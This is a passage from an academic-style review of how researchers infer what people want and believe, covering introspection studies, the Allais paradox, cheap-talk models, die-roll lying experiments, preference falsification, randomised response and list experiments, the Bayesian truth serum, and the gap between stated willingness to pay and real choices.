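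Morris and colleagues tested Nisbett and Wilson's idea that people explain themselves as an onlooker would. They showed each person's choices to someone else and paid that observer for accuracy. The observers' average correlations were about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, well below those of the people who had made the choices. So people seem to know something about their choices that an observer can't see. This may be direct awareness or knowledge of their own past, such as remembering that they have always hated small rooms. The researchers doubt the second explanation, because people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, but they don't rule it out.

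The researchers also asked 147 decision scientists to predict the result for homes. The average prediction was 0.44, and only three predicted 0.80 or higher. Experts who had learned about confabulation had apparently come to overestimate it.

These findings are compatible with the stocking experiment. Morris and colleagues gave people a list of everything that could matter and told them at the start to notice how they were choosing. The shoppers had no such list, and few people would think to put position on one. People rarely choose from a table of features in everyday life, so their accuracy may well be lower there. Accuracy in the study by Morris and colleagues also varied greatly between people, from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and those who described themselves as insightful were no more accurate than others.

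A recent student thesis, by contrast, seems to show that people are poor at identifying what drives their choices. Farber (2026) had 471 people make 27 choices between foods that differed in nine features. Only 12.9 per cent named as most important the feature that their choices suggested, compared with about 11 per cent expected by chance. But Morris and colleagues had found in simulations that they needed about 100 choices to measure accurately how much weight one person gave each feature. With only 27, errors in the calculated weights could explain much of the mismatch.

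Even an accurate report of how much weight someone gave a factor doesn't fully settle what they want or believe. A man who gives little weight to traffic when choosing a home may not mind noise, or may believe that the homes have thick windows. He may also think, in hindsight, that he should have given traffic more weight. Morris and colleagues asked people which method they thought one should use to choose, but didn't analyse the answers in this paper. Other researchers have focused their experiments on that question.

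### Whether people stand by a choice

If someone correctly says that a choice was a mistake, we can stop treating it as evidence of what she wants. The French economist Maurice Allais devised the problem that researchers have used most to study this. In it, people choose first between A and B, then between C and D. The table shows what each option pays, in millions of francs.

| Option | 1 chance in 100 | 10 chances in 100 | 89 chances in 100 |
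|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| B | 0 | 500 | 100 |
| C | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 500 | 0 |

Many people choose A and D. The last column is the same for A and B, and the same for C and D, so it seems irrelevant to either choice. Without it, the two choices are identical. If u gives the value of each sum to the person, maximising expected utility means that she prefers A to B only if

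0.11 × u(100) > 0.10 × u(500) + 0.01 × u(0)

and prefers D to C only if the inequality goes the other way. No values of money satisfy both. Either she has made a mistake, or she wants something that the calculation leaves out, such as the certainty of becoming rich.

The statistician Leonard Savage, a leading defender of expected utility, changed his answers to fit the theory and wrote that he had "corrected an error". Allais thought that a prudent person could reasonably choose A and D. Mongin (2017), in *Allais Paradox*, shows that Allais wanted to settle the matter with experiments on what rational people choose when they think carefully. Allais mostly asked decision theorists, which makes sense only if people with a reputation for theory are rational.

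Later researchers let ordinary participants reflect. In 1968, Kenneth MacCrimmon gave business people written arguments for and against such choices, and then interviewed them. The participants moved towards Savage's position, but an interviewer can easily persuade someone while meaning only to clarify an argument. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky (1974), whose work Armstrong and Mindermann cite, therefore replaced the interview with a second round of choices. Before choosing again, each of their 29 participants read an argument against their first choices. Few changed their minds, and 17 of the 29 ended up choosing as Allais would. The choices were hypothetical and the group was small, but later experiments with real payments have supported the result.

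Slovic and Tversky also asked 39 other people to rate the arguments before choosing. This time the choices differed sharply from the ratings, and according to Mongin the researchers didn't know how to reconcile the two experiments. MacCrimmon and Stig Larsson found a similar mismatch in 1979. Ten of their 19 participants always chose as expected utility requires in one set of problems, yet on average they gave its rules lower marks than a rule that favours certainty. So the rules people follow can differ from the ones they approve of most.

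### Endorsing a rule and then breaking it

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, gave people a financial incentive to think about rules for choosing before showing them any particular choice. They call a choice a mistake if it breaks a rule and the person would not stand by the choice after understanding what the rule implies. Their 110 participants, mainly students at Ohio State University, considered six standard rules. One was transitivity, which says that if you choose X over Y and Y over Z, you should choose X over Z. Another was independence, which people break when they choose A and D in Allais's problem. For each rule, participants could let the rule make a later choice for them or make that choice themselves. They then chose between lotteries that the researchers had picked because people often break the rules when choosing between them.

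On average, about 85 per cent of participants accepted each rule. To check whether people would accept any rule they were offered, Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the opposite of each one, such as choosing C over A when you prefer A to B and B to C. Only about 10 per cent accepted these. But participants who accepted a standard rule broke it 30 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for those who hadn't accepted it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

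Finally, the researchers showed participants each case where they had broken a rule they had accepted. Participants could drop the rule, change their choices or leave both unchanged. The researchers later ran a shorter online version, focused on independence and its opposite, with 500 people. The table gives the percentage of violations that ended in each way. In the remaining cases, people made other changes.

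| Rule and setting | Changed nothing | Dropped the rule | Changed choices to fit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six standard rules, laboratory | 37 | 13 | 47 |
| Their opposites, laboratory | 33 | 35 | 20 |
| Independence, laboratory | 47 | 16 | 34 |
| Independence, online | 40 | 24 | 31 |
| Opposite of independence, online | 41 | 22 | 31 |

Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that many of the original choices were mistakes. In a Caltech article, Nielsen explains that this is awkward for economists who rely on revealed preferences, because if a choice may have been a mistake, they also need to know which principles the person likes. On this view, a financial adviser could sometimes help a client by giving her something she wouldn't have chosen.

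A sceptic would say that accepting a rule and revising a choice are just two more responses that depend on how the researchers ask. The screen told people that their choices didn't fit a rule they had accepted, and some may have revised their choices to look consistent. The laboratory results count against this as a complete explanation. Someone who only wanted to look consistent would have been as willing to change choices to fit the opposite rules, but people more often dropped those rules.

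The online results are much less reassuring. People who had accepted the opposite of independence changed their choices to fit it exactly as often as people who had accepted independence itself. Nielsen and Rehbeck suspect, plausibly, that people online paid less attention. They also found that participants with below-average scores on a test of careful reasoning were about twice as likely to change their choices to fit independence as to drop it. Those with above-average scores did the two about equally often. If revisions corrected errors that people could see on reflection, one might expect careful thinkers to favour the rule more. So the case for treating violations as mistakes is weakest for independence, the rule that Savage and Allais disagreed about.

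### Telling a correction from a response to pressure

Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, changed several features of this design that might have favoured the rules. They called the rules "choice assistants" and left out the opposite rules, which could make the standard ones look good by comparison. People reviewed all the choices that a rule applied to together, including choices that obeyed it, even if they had never accepted the rule. The researchers also displayed most of the lotteries so that people could see when they might regret a choice.

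Participants in this study accepted the four rules 61 per cent of the time on average. Herweg and colleagues called a violation a mistake if the person ended up accepting and obeying the rule, and intentional if the person ended up rejecting the rule and still breaking it. About 70 per cent of the violations that clearly fitted one of these definitions were intentional. When the researchers counted only people who had accepted the rule at the start, as Nielsen and Rehbeck had done, the intentional share fell by about 30 percentage points for each rule (from 73 to 43 per cent for transitivity, for example). Much of the disagreement between the two studies therefore comes from whose choices they count.

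The new definitions have their own bias, towards counting violations as intentional. Someone who rejects a rule, breaks it and then changes nothing counts as breaking it intentionally, even if she is only tired or bored. To count as having made a mistake, she has to change her choices. Herweg and colleagues point out that people changed their minds about the rule in 29 per cent of the intentional cases, compared with 3 per cent of the mistakes, so they weren't always leaving their answers unchanged, but in the remaining intentional cases they might have done so out of tiredness or boredom. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, people left more violations unrevised towards the end, which also suggests fatigue, though the increase was small except in a version that gave people more to revise.

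How researchers display a choice can also affect whether there is anything to revise. One of Herweg and colleagues' lotteries gave the same chance of 30 euros as another and a slightly better chance of 9 euros, so it was better by any ordinary standard. When the display showed what both lotteries would pay for each range of winning numbers, 52 per cent of people chose the worse lottery in at least one of two such problems. When it listed each lottery's prizes in order with their chances, nobody did. The list may have helped people avoid a mistake, but it also hid the fact that someone who chose the better lottery might get nothing on a number that would have won 30 euros with the other, so people who wanted to avoid that regret could not see how to do so.

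A better experiment would combine features of both designs. It would show the opposite rules to a randomly chosen half of the participants, to test whether seeing them makes the standard rules look better and to measure how readily people go along with any rule. Everyone should review their choices, whether or not they accepted or broke a rule, and should have to actively choose whether to keep or change them. They should also see the best argument on each side, since a rule presented without objections has an unfair advantage.

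Mongin also suggests giving people new problems after they have considered the rules, then checking whether each person's later choices fit the rules she accepted. Someone who changes an old answer may only be copying what the rule recommends on the screen, but she has to understand the rule to apply it to a new problem. Mongin knows of only one attempt at this test, a doctoral thesis from 2017. Among the participants whose choices and principles agreed, more accepted a rule favouring certainty than accepted the rules of expected utility.

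Such a test could show that someone's considered choices are stable and match her principles. To conclude that her first choice was a mistake, we would also have to assume that her considered choice shows what she wanted all along. That assumption is safe if she misread a number, but less so if she had no settled preference at first. One of Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants wrote that the choices that broke the rule had been the hardest to make, and that the rule's picks had replaced them all in the end. That person may not have had a settled preference before applying the rule, so the revised choices needn't show what the person wanted the first time.

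## Lying and strategic speech

The people in these experiments had little to gain by misstating which lottery they wanted, but in other situations people often gain by misstating what they want or believe. Suppose Ana runs a project at work, and when her manager asks how likely she thinks it is to succeed, she says "very likely". If she only wants the company to spend its money well, her answer is good evidence of what she believes. If she wants a bigger budget, her answer may be strategic speech, chosen for its effect on her manager whether or not it is true.

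The manager could discount her answer by the right amount if he knew how badly she wanted the budget, but that is part of what he hopes to learn by talking to her. If he knew what she believed, he could infer what she wanted from any exaggeration, but he doesn't know that either. Lewis's exception for speakers with a reason to deceive has the same problem, because deciding whether a speaker has such a reason requires already knowing what she wants and believes.

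### What a biased speaker can convey

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much a listener can learn from a speaker whose aims differ from the listener's. Economists call this kind of communication cheap talk because the words don't directly affect anyone's payoff. In *Lecture 4* of an MIT course, Wolitzky (2024) goes through a simple version that fits Ana's case.

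Ana privately thinks her project will succeed with probability θ. Before she speaks, her manager considers every value of θ from 0 to 1 equally likely. After she speaks, he gives her a share, a, of the full budget. He wants a to equal θ, and his loss is (a − θ)². She wants a slightly larger share, θ + b, and her loss is (a − θ − b)². They both know her bias, b.

If the manager believed whatever Ana said, she would overstate her belief by b. If he subtracted b to allow for that, she would overstate it by 2b. So she can't convey exactly what she believes. In an equilibrium, Ana and the manager each do the best they can given what the other does. Crawford and Sobel proved that in every equilibrium Ana in effect tells the manager only which of several intervals her belief falls in.

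He then gives her the midpoint of that interval. If her belief is exactly on the boundary between two intervals, she must be indifferent between naming the lower and the upper one, so the share she wants must be halfway between their midpoints. For a boundary at θ₁, with the next boundaries at θ₀ below and θ₂ above, that means

θ₂ − θ₁ = (θ₁ − θ₀) + 4b

so each interval is longer than the one below it by 4b.

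Take b = 1/20, so that Ana wants five percentage points more of the budget than her belief would justify. Each interval is then 0.2 longer than the last. If there are three and the first has length L, then

L + (L + 0.2) + (L + 0.4) = 1

which gives L = 0.13, and the boundaries are at about 0.13 and 0.47. A fourth interval won't fit, because L would have to be negative. So Ana can usefully say at most three different things, such as "poor", "fair" and "good", and the manager responds with 7, 30 or 73 per cent of the budget. If b is 1/4, even two intervals won't fit, and he learns nothing from her at that level of bias or any higher one.

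"Good" is the vaguest of the three words because Ana is tempted to overstate the project's quality. "Poor" is the most precise, since she is unlikely to say it if she thinks well of the project. Hearing one of the three words still eliminates about 81 per cent of the loss the manager would expect if he decided without asking her. But the words have these meanings only because Ana and the manager both expect them to. There is always another equilibrium, which economists call babbling, in which he ignores everything she says and she has no reason to choose her words with care.

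In the experiments in *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games*, speakers conveyed less as their interests diverged from the listener's, as the model predicts. But their messages were consistently more informative than it predicts, which suggests that many people would rather not lie even when lying would benefit them.

Ana may also do better by telling the truth if she deals with her manager repeatedly. *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025) models a relationship in which a biased speaker can report truthfully and the listener responds with a compromise between what each wants. Both keep to this arrangement because breaking it would make later talk less informative. Under this arrangement, the manager would learn exactly what Ana believes, but he has to know her bias to offer the compromise.

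### When the listener doesn't know the bias

The manager knows Ana's bias, b, so he knows what she wants before she speaks and has to infer only what she believes. Suppose instead that he thinks her bias is 1/20 when it is 1/4. She will say "good" whenever she thinks the project has more than a 27 per cent chance of success, and he will take her to mean at least 47 per cent.

A listener who knows he is unsure of a speaker's motives will be more careful, but this also makes it harder for honest speakers to be believed. Morgan and Stocken (2003), in *An Analysis of Stock Recommendations*, studied investors who don't know whether a financial analyst shares their interests. They found that any such uncertainty prevents even an analyst who does share them from revealing everything he knows. Under some conditions, this analyst can credibly report bad news but never good news. That makes sense if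 investors are worried about analysts who want to raise a stock's price, since those analysts would report good news whether or not it was true.

Knowing the speaker's bias doesn't always help the listener. *To Disclose or Not to Disclose* presents a model in which disclosing the bias never benefits either of them. A variation on Ana's case shows how this can happen. She may like the project and want 25 points more of the budget than her belief justifies, or she may be tired of it and want 25 points less. The manager thinks these equally likely. If he knew which was true, he could learn nothing from her, because a bias of 25 points is too large in either direction.

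If the manager doesn't know Ana's bias, he can still learn something from her answer. A keen Ana says "good" whenever she puts the chance of success above 25 per cent, and a weary Ana says it only when she puts the chance above 75. When the manager hears "good", his best estimate of her belief is 69 per cent, so he gives her 69 per cent of the budget. When he hears "poor", he gives her 31 per cent. Whether she is keen or weary, Ana wouldn't gain by answering differently. The manager makes better decisions than he would if he knew her bias, but he can't tell a keen Ana who gives the project a 30 per cent chance from a weary one who gives it 80. Her answer, like her taking the umbrella, is evidence about what she believes and what she wants together.

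Some models also include a penalty for lying, such as guilt or a fine. *Truth and Deception* (2026) finds that when the speaker's benefit from misleading people is uncertain, a higher penalty can make reports depend less on the speaker's motives and more on what the words ordinarily mean, but also more on the noise in the language itself. So raising the penalty doesn't necessarily make reports easier to interpret.

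### How much people lie

Researchers have measured how often people lie for money by studying statements with known odds of being true. In Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi's (2008) experiment, people roll a die in private and are paid according to the result they report. Nobody can catch them lying, and they earn nothing extra for being honest. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi therefore argued that anyone who passes up a profitable lie must be following a social rule or a preference.

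Suppose people roll a six-sided die and receive as many dollars as the number they report. They will earn $3.50 on average if they all tell the truth and $6 if they all report a six, so they can gain at most $2.50 on average by lying. If they earn $4.10 on average, they have gained 60 cents, or about a quarter of that maximum.

Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2019), in *Preferences for Truth-telling*, pooled 429 experimental treatments in which people could earn more by lying. The data came from 90 papers and more than 44,000 participants in 47 countries. On average, people gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. The most they could earn ranged from a few cents to about 50 dollars, and higher stakes made little difference. The paper's own experiments suggested that people want to be honest and also want to be seen as honest, and the second motive makes telling the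 truth partly strategic too.

These averages don't show how many people lied. People would take a quarter of the possible gain if a quarter of them always said six and the rest were honest, or if three-quarters of them added one to every roll below six and the rest were honest. The full pattern of reports can help tell these cases apart for a group, but not for any one person who reports a six.

More recent studies have found very different shares of liars. In two experiments reported in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), about 95 per cent of people reported ten die rolls honestly when each roll could earn them at most 6 cents. But when others had a machine report for them and set its goal on a dial from accuracy to profit, only about 15 per cent chose honesty. Apparently many people who wouldn't lie themselves will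 have a machine lie for them if they don't have to tell it to explicitly.

*New psychology research shows people consistently overestimate how much others lie* (Dolan, 2026) describes 11 experiments by Jareef Martuza and colleagues with 7,340 people. In most of them, people silently guessed a number, saw a die roll and said whether they had guessed correctly. One guess in six should be right, so if 42 per cent claim success, about 30 per cent of those who guessed wrong must have lied. Roughly 30 per cent did cheat, and participants overestimated the share by 13.6 percentage points on average. An observer with ordinary views about other people would therefore start out expecting too little honesty, which limits how much they can learn even from repeated reports.

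Discover's *The Many Kinds of Dishonesty* describes a study by David Pascual-Ezama and colleagues that found much more dishonesty than the others. They asked 172 volunteers to roll a virtual die on a website that secretly recorded the results, so they could check each report. They classed 60 per cent of the volunteers as less than fully honest. Some had lied about the number they rolled, and others had been dishonest in different ways. A broad definition of dishonesty probably explains some of the gap between this study and the others, but the people, the stakes and the task also differed. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Meta-Analysis on the Psychology of Lying* covers 565 studies and links dishonesty to age and gender, which is another reason not to apply one average to everybody.

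All of these lies were about small facts, and the liars faced no penalty if anyone suspected them of lying. We can't assume that people are equally honest about what they want, or when they could lose a job or go to prison for telling the truth.

### Hiding what one wants from the government

Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, used the term preference falsification for when people who dislike their government hide their desire for change because the opposition looks weak. This can make a government look safe even when almost nobody wants it.

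Suppose ten people all want the government to go, but differ in how many others must be protesting before they join. One will protest alone, two are waiting for two others, and the remaining seven are waiting for three, four, five, six, seven, eight and nine others respectively. At first only one person protests, and an observer would think that nearly everyone was content. Then one of the two who were waiting for two others becomes slightly braver and joins the single protester. There are now enough protesters for the next person to join, and each new arrival brings in another until all ten are protesting. All ten still want what they wanted at the start, and only one has become more willing to protest.

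East Germans who publicly supported their government in 1989 apparently misled one another, as well as the government, about what they wanted. In May, the government announced that nearly 99 per cent of voters had supported its candidates in local elections. Officials had inflated the figure, but many voters did hand in an unmarked ballot, which counted as a vote in favour, without going into the booth. The Berlin Wall fell in November, and in the free election of March 1990 the successor to the ruling party won about 16 per cent of the vote. When the Allensbach Institute asked East Germans that spring whether, a year earlier, they had expected such a peaceful revolution, only 5 per cent gave an unqualified yes.

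Some of the fall from 99 to 16 per cent may reflect real changes of mind, since people had new reasons to want a different government once reunification looked possible. Asking them afterwards wouldn't show how much. *Ronald Reagan tells a joke about buying a car*, a blog post that summarises Kuran's later article on 1989, notes that people who join a winning movement late tend to say they had long opposed the old regime. What people said both before and after the revolution depended on who seemed to be winning. Still, Kuran told Yascha Mounk in an interview that people don't like falsifying their preferences, so we might expect many of them to be honest if it were safe.

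### Getting the truth from a group

Survey researchers have tried to do this by hiding each person's answer from the interviewer. In 1965 Stanley Warner proposed a method called randomised response. In one later version, the interviewer asks a sensitive question, such as "Do you want the government to go?", and each person privately rolls a die. Anyone who rolls a one says "yes", anyone who rolls a six says "no", and everyone else answers truthfully. If π is the share of people who want the government to go, then

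share answering "yes" = 1/6 + (4/6) × π

so if 40 per cent say "yes", π is 35 per cent.

This method estimates what share of the population wants the government to go, but gives only a probability for each person. Someone who says "yes" has a 73 per cent chance of wanting it to go, compared with 10 per cent for someone who says "no". Because of the extra randomness, the researcher also needs more than twice as many people to match the precision of truthful answers to a direct question.

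The method assumes that people will follow the rules and tell the truth once a "yes" no longer reveals their view. But a loyal citizen who rolls a one has to say that she wants the government to go, and she may refuse. If one person in ten always says "no" whatever the die shows, the share of "yes" answers falls from 40 to 36 per cent, and the estimate falls from 35 to 29. The lying experiments give some reason to worry about this, since quite a few people in them misreport a private die roll for a few cents.

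In a list experiment, the researcher randomly divides people into two groups and gives one group a list of four harmless statements, such as "I enjoy walking". The other group gets the same list plus the sensitive statement. People say how many of the statements are true of them, but not which ones. If the average is 2.1 in the first group and 2.4 in the second, about 30 per cent of people agree with the sensitive statement.

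This again identifies only the share of the population that holds the attitude. The researcher learns a respondent's own attitude only if the respondent's count is zero or five. The method assumes that adding the sensitive statement doesn't change how people count the others, and that they count it honestly. Someone who agrees with all five may say four to hide her attitude. Timothy Frye and colleagues used list experiments in Russia in early 2015 and estimated that about 80 per cent of people supported Vladimir Putin, within ten percentage points of what people said when asked directly. So fear of the interviewer probably explained only a small part of his high ratings at that time, provided that Russians believed the list protected them.

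Drazen Prelec took a different approach in 2004 with the Bayesian truth serum, which pays people for their answers although nobody can check them. Each person answers a question and predicts how others will answer. She gets a higher score if her answer turns out to be more common than people predicted:

score = ln (share who give her answer ÷ average share predicted for it)

where the average is a geometric one. She also earns something for predicting accurately.

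Suppose the question is whether people like raw eel. Everyone agrees beforehand that the share who do is either 60 or 20 per cent, and that the two are equally likely. Someone who likes eel can treat her own taste as evidence, which raises the probability of the higher share to 75 per cent. She therefore predicts that half of people will say "yes". Someone who dislikes it predicts that a third will. The table shows the scores if everyone else is honest.

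| Answer | If 60% like eel | If 20% like eel | Average expected by someone who likes eel | Average expected by someone who dislikes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.34 | −0.59 | 0.11 | −0.28 |
| "No" | −0.34 | 0.24 | −0.19 | 0.05 |

Both kinds of people expect to score higher by telling the truth, so the truth serum can identify what each individual likes. The other two methods can't do this, but they need weaker assumptions. The truth serum requires people to start with the same view of the possibilities, treat their own taste as evidence about other people's, expect others to be honest, and care more about the score than about anything they could gain by lying. The last condition fails, for example, if a high score earns a few euros and a citizen who wants a revolution is afraid to tell the police.

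Even when all of this holds, the scores don't depend on what the words mean. If everyone who liked eel said "no", everyone who disliked it said "yes", and they all changed their predictions to match, everyone would score the same as before. This is another mirror-image account, and we can reject it only by assuming people use "yes" and "no" in the ordinary way.

In practice, the method seems to make people more careful. In *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, researchers asked people which brand names and scientific terms they recognised, a third of which were invented. The scores heavily penalised claims to recognise the invented items, and people paid by score made fewer such claims. This is good evidence about statements researchers can check. Applying it to tastes requires assuming that people lie about their tastes much as they lie about checkable statements,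 an assumption Armstrong also needed for his lie detector.

John, Loewenstein and Prelec (2012), in *Measuring the prevalence of questionable research practices with incentives for truth telling*, surveyed over 2,000 psychologists anonymously about practices that can make research misleading. Psychologists given incentives to be truthful admitted to more of these practices, and the difference was larger for practices they considered harder to defend. We would expect this if the others had been hiding embarrassing conduct. But the extra admissions reflect extra honesty only if hardly anyone admits to things they haven't done.

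### Whether honesty is a finding or an assumption

The best argument for treating general honesty as an empirical finding is that the die-roll experiments could have turned out differently. Everyone could have reported a six, as economists who assumed that people care only about money would have predicted. The researchers didn't have to trust any participant, because they knew how often an honest group would report each number. Pascual-Ezama and colleagues could also compare each report with the actual roll. Honesty varies so much between experiments that it seems to be something researchers have to measure and can't sensibly settle in advance.

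Those who consider honesty an assumption can reply that the researchers already had to know what the participants meant by "six". The researchers could test their understanding of the word by asking people to name the number on a die when nobody gains by lying, but the test works only if people tell the truth in such cases. Children could hardly learn number words from adults who used them at random. Davidson and Lewis applied much the same argument to language as a whole. The experiments also assume that participants wanted more money. Someone who didn't care about a few cents might have truthfully reported a "three" without being tempted to lie, so the report would not be a sign of honesty.

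Readers of the research also have to trust the researchers. In 2021 a leading journal retracted a well-known study of how to make people more honest after other scientists showed that some of its data were fabricated.

The second answer seems right about ordinary speech, because we can recognise a lie only if we assume that people usually tell the truth. The first is right about how often people lie when they have something to gain, since experiments have changed informed opinion on this. But such experiments are much harder to run on wants. A fair die shows a six one time in six, so if 40 per cent of people report a six, some of them must be lying. If 40 per cent say they want a new government, we have no known odds to compare that figure with.

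## Stated values compared with real choices

For most wants, researchers have no known odds to check people's answers against, but they can compare what people say they would pay for something with what they pay when someone asks for the money. Economists have done this many times, because governments and companies often need to know the value of things nobody can buy yet. People usually say they would pay more than they do. A payment depends on people's beliefs and mistakes as well as on what they want, so their answer is sometimes better evidence of what they want.

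### Two ways of asking

In contingent valuation, researchers describe a change, such as cleaning up a river, and ask people what they would pay for it. In a common version, each person says yes or no to a single amount, which varies from person to person. If 70 per cent say yes to £10 a year and 50 per cent say yes to £25, the researchers conclude that the typical person values a clean river at about £25 a year.

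In a choice experiment, people choose repeatedly between options that differ in several features, including price. Researchers then calculate how much weight each feature had, as Morris and colleagues did for homes and films. If a riverside path adds 0.6 to an option's score and each extra pound of yearly cost subtracts 0.03, the path is worth 0.6/0.03 = £20 a year. Xhakollari, Asioli and Nayga, in *Mitigating hypothetical bias in choice Experiments*, cite a count of 727 articles using choice experiments in applied economics journals in 2020.

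### How large the gap is

Economists call the difference between stated and real payments hypothetical bias. *Factors Explaining Hypothetical Bias* (Atozou, Tamini and colleagues, 2020) lists six earlier reviews. The first, from 2001, covered 29 studies and found that people overstated their payments by a factor of about three. Atozou and colleagues analysed 462 comparisons from 87 studies. The ratio of stated to real payments averaged 2.11, but the median was only 1.41, because a few studies found very large gaps. Averaging ratios also exaggerates the bias. If people state twice what they pay in one study and half of what they pay in another, the average ratio is 1.25, although the errors are in opposite directions.

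The gap seems to be smaller for ordinary purchases. In *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, Schmidt and Bijmolt (2019) combined 77 studies and found that people overstated what they would pay by 21 per cent on average, and by more for expensive and specialised products. They also found that direct questions came closer to real payments than choice experiments and other indirect methods did. In *Understanding Hypothetical Bias*, Penn and Hu (2018) reviewed 131 studies of many kinds of goods and found instead that choice experiments reduced the gap.

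Sometimes there is no clear gap between what people say they would choose and what they actually choose. Engler, Gutsche and Ziegler (2025), in *Does the willingness to pay for sustainable investments differ*, studied more than 2,100 investors in Germany and France. The investors were not significantly more willing to give up money for sustainable investments when the choice was hypothetical than when it had real financial consequences.

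In health research, answers predict some choices much better than others. Zhang, Ho and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction accuracy of discrete choice experiments in health-related research*, pooled ten studies that compared predictions from choice experiments with what people later did. The predictions were right for 89 per cent of those who took up a treatment, test or vaccine, but for only 52 per cent of those who didn't, though the rates varied greatly between studies. Suppose that 100 out of 200 people get a vaccine. At these rates, researchers would predict that 137 people would get it, and they would be right about 65 per cent of them. They would predict that the other 63 would refuse, and they would be right about 83 per cent of them. So in this example a predicted refusal is more likely to be right than a predicted acceptance.

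### When an answer can make a difference

Richard Carson and Theodore Groves argued that how truthfully people answer a survey depends on what they think will happen because of it. If they think nobody will act on their answers, economic theory doesn't predict what they will say, since no answer benefits them more than another.

Suppose instead that the government will clean the river and charge every household £25 a year if enough people say yes. Let q₁ be the chance that this happens if Ana says yes, and q₀ the smaller chance if she says no. If v is how much better off she would be with the clean river and the bill, saying yes changes her expected utility by

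(q₁ − q₀) × v

which is positive only if she wants the project at that price. Her best answer is therefore the honest one, even if her influence is tiny.

How closely stated values match real choices depends on the details of the question. If a charity asks Ana whether she would donate £25 to a future river fund, she may say yes just to encourage the charity to start the fund, since she can decide later whether to pay. When the charity asks for the money, she may keep it and hope that other people give enough. Her answer then overstates what the river is worth to her, and her refusal to pay understates it.

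Carson, Groves and List tested the theory in the field in *Consequentiality*. They had people vote on whether to provide a public good, and varied the chance that the vote would be binding. More people voted yes when the vote couldn't be binding, which wouldn't happen if people always answered truthfully. When it had some chance of being binding, they voted much as they did when it was certain to be. This is good evidence for the theory, but the researchers could tell people exactly how likely the vote was to matter, whereas people answering a national survey have to guess.

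Penn and Hu also found that the gap shrinks when researchers emphasise that answers have consequences. Quality Assurance Magazine's *Consumer spending surveys may not tell real story* puts the reduction at 95 per cent. Another popular remedy is to warn people that respondents tend to overstate what they would pay. Xhakollari and colleagues examined twelve studies of such warnings, and only three found that the warnings clearly worked. Even when a warning closes the gap, it may not have made anyone more truthful, because people may simply lower their figures after hearing it, even if those figures were right.

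### What might explain the difference

Suppose Ana tells an interviewer that she would give £40 to clean the river, then gives £15 when a collector comes to the door. There are at least five possible explanations for the difference, and they lead to different conclusions about what she wants. The term "hypothetical bias" suggests that her answer was wrong and that the payment shows what cleaning the river is worth to her.

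| Explanation | What the river is worth to her | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| She wanted to impress the interviewer | Nearer £15 | She names a lower figure in private |
| She forgot about her other expenses | Nearer £15 | She names a lower figure after a reminder of her budget, or if she earns money for predicting her donation correctly |
| She meant to give £40 but was reluctant to part with it at the door | Nearer £40 | She accepts an offer to commit the £40 in advance |
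| The interviewer didn't say who else would pay or how clean the river would get | Either figure, depending on the details | The gap closes when the interviewer and collector describe the same scheme |
| She gave the £15 suggested on the form, or didn't know how dirty the river was | Possibly £40 | She gives more without the suggestion, or after learning about the river |

None of this evidence is decisive alone. For example, Ana might commit the £40 in advance to impress whoever makes the offer. Several explanations can also be true at once. But a researcher could estimate how much each factor contributes by varying privacy, information and the suggested donation separately, with many people.

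Reviews of past studies give some support to the idea that the gap between stated values and real choices often comes from the question itself. *Task familiarity and contextual cues predict hypothetical bias in a meta-analysis* (2012) reports that variables from traditional theory didn't explain the gap consistently, and that adding task familiarity and contextual cues substantially improved the explanation. We would expect this if people who face an unfamiliar question fill in missing details for themselves.

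### When choices mislead

In *How are Preferences Revealed?* (2008), Beshears, Choi and colleagues distinguish the preferences people's choices reveal from the ones that represent their actual interests. They think the two are most likely to differ when people accept a default, face complicated options, have little experience, respond to marketing, or weigh immediate drawbacks against future benefits.

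Defaults provide the clearest evidence that choices don't always reveal what people want. Four American companies changed how employees joined their retirement savings plans. Six months after starting work, between 25 and 43 per cent of employees were in the plan if they had to sign up, compared with between 86 and 96 per cent if the company enrolled them automatically and let them leave. A gap this large is unlikely to reflect a difference in how many employees wanted to save.

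Ignorance can distort choices too. American workers on average said shares in their own employer were less risky than a diversified fund. If a worker puts all her savings into her employer's shares, we might conclude that she likes risk, when she may be trying to avoid it. Asking her how risky she thinks the shares are would help us tell which is true, just as asking proposers about their beliefs did in the ultimatum game.

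A person's choices can also conflict over time. Beshears and colleagues imagine an investment that costs 4 units of effort and brings a benefit of 6 one period later. Suppose a woman gives costs and benefits half weight unless they are immediate. In advance, she values the investment at −2 + 3 = 1 and plans to make it. When the time comes, the cost gets full weight, so she values the investment at −4 + 3 = −1 and doesn't make it. Both are real choices, and neither shows which one she would endorse. If she says beforehand that she wants to invest, her statement matches her earlier choice but contradicts her later one.

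Beshears and colleagues suggest combining six methods to find out what is in people's interests:

- estimating a model that represents both people's biases and their preferences;
- requiring people to choose without a default;
- giving more weight to choices made after long experience;
- averaging many people's choices, so that random errors cancel out;
- asking people what they prefer;
- consulting experts, and looking at what well-informed people choose.

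The first method needs explicit rules about which of the estimated preferences to respect. For example, a researcher may respect someone's dislike of risk but not her impatience. These rules are normative assumptions in Armstrong's sense and can't be derived from the data. Other methods also need such rules, though less obviously. Experience is a good guide only if people learn what suits them and don't just get used to what they have. There is good evidence of learning in some cases. New credit card holders pay four times as much in fees as experienced ones, and paying a fee one month makes someone about a third less likely to pay it the next. It seems unlikely that the early fees reflect a preference for paying late.

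In one company, two-thirds of the employees surveyed said they were saving too little. Of those, a third planned to save more within two months, but almost none did. About 70 per cent of American smokers said they wanted to quit. Beshears and colleagues think it would be strange to infer someone's interests without considering her own view, though they don't take such statements at face value. Economists often object that people may say things to make a good impression, but Beshears and colleagues reply that people also do things for that reason.

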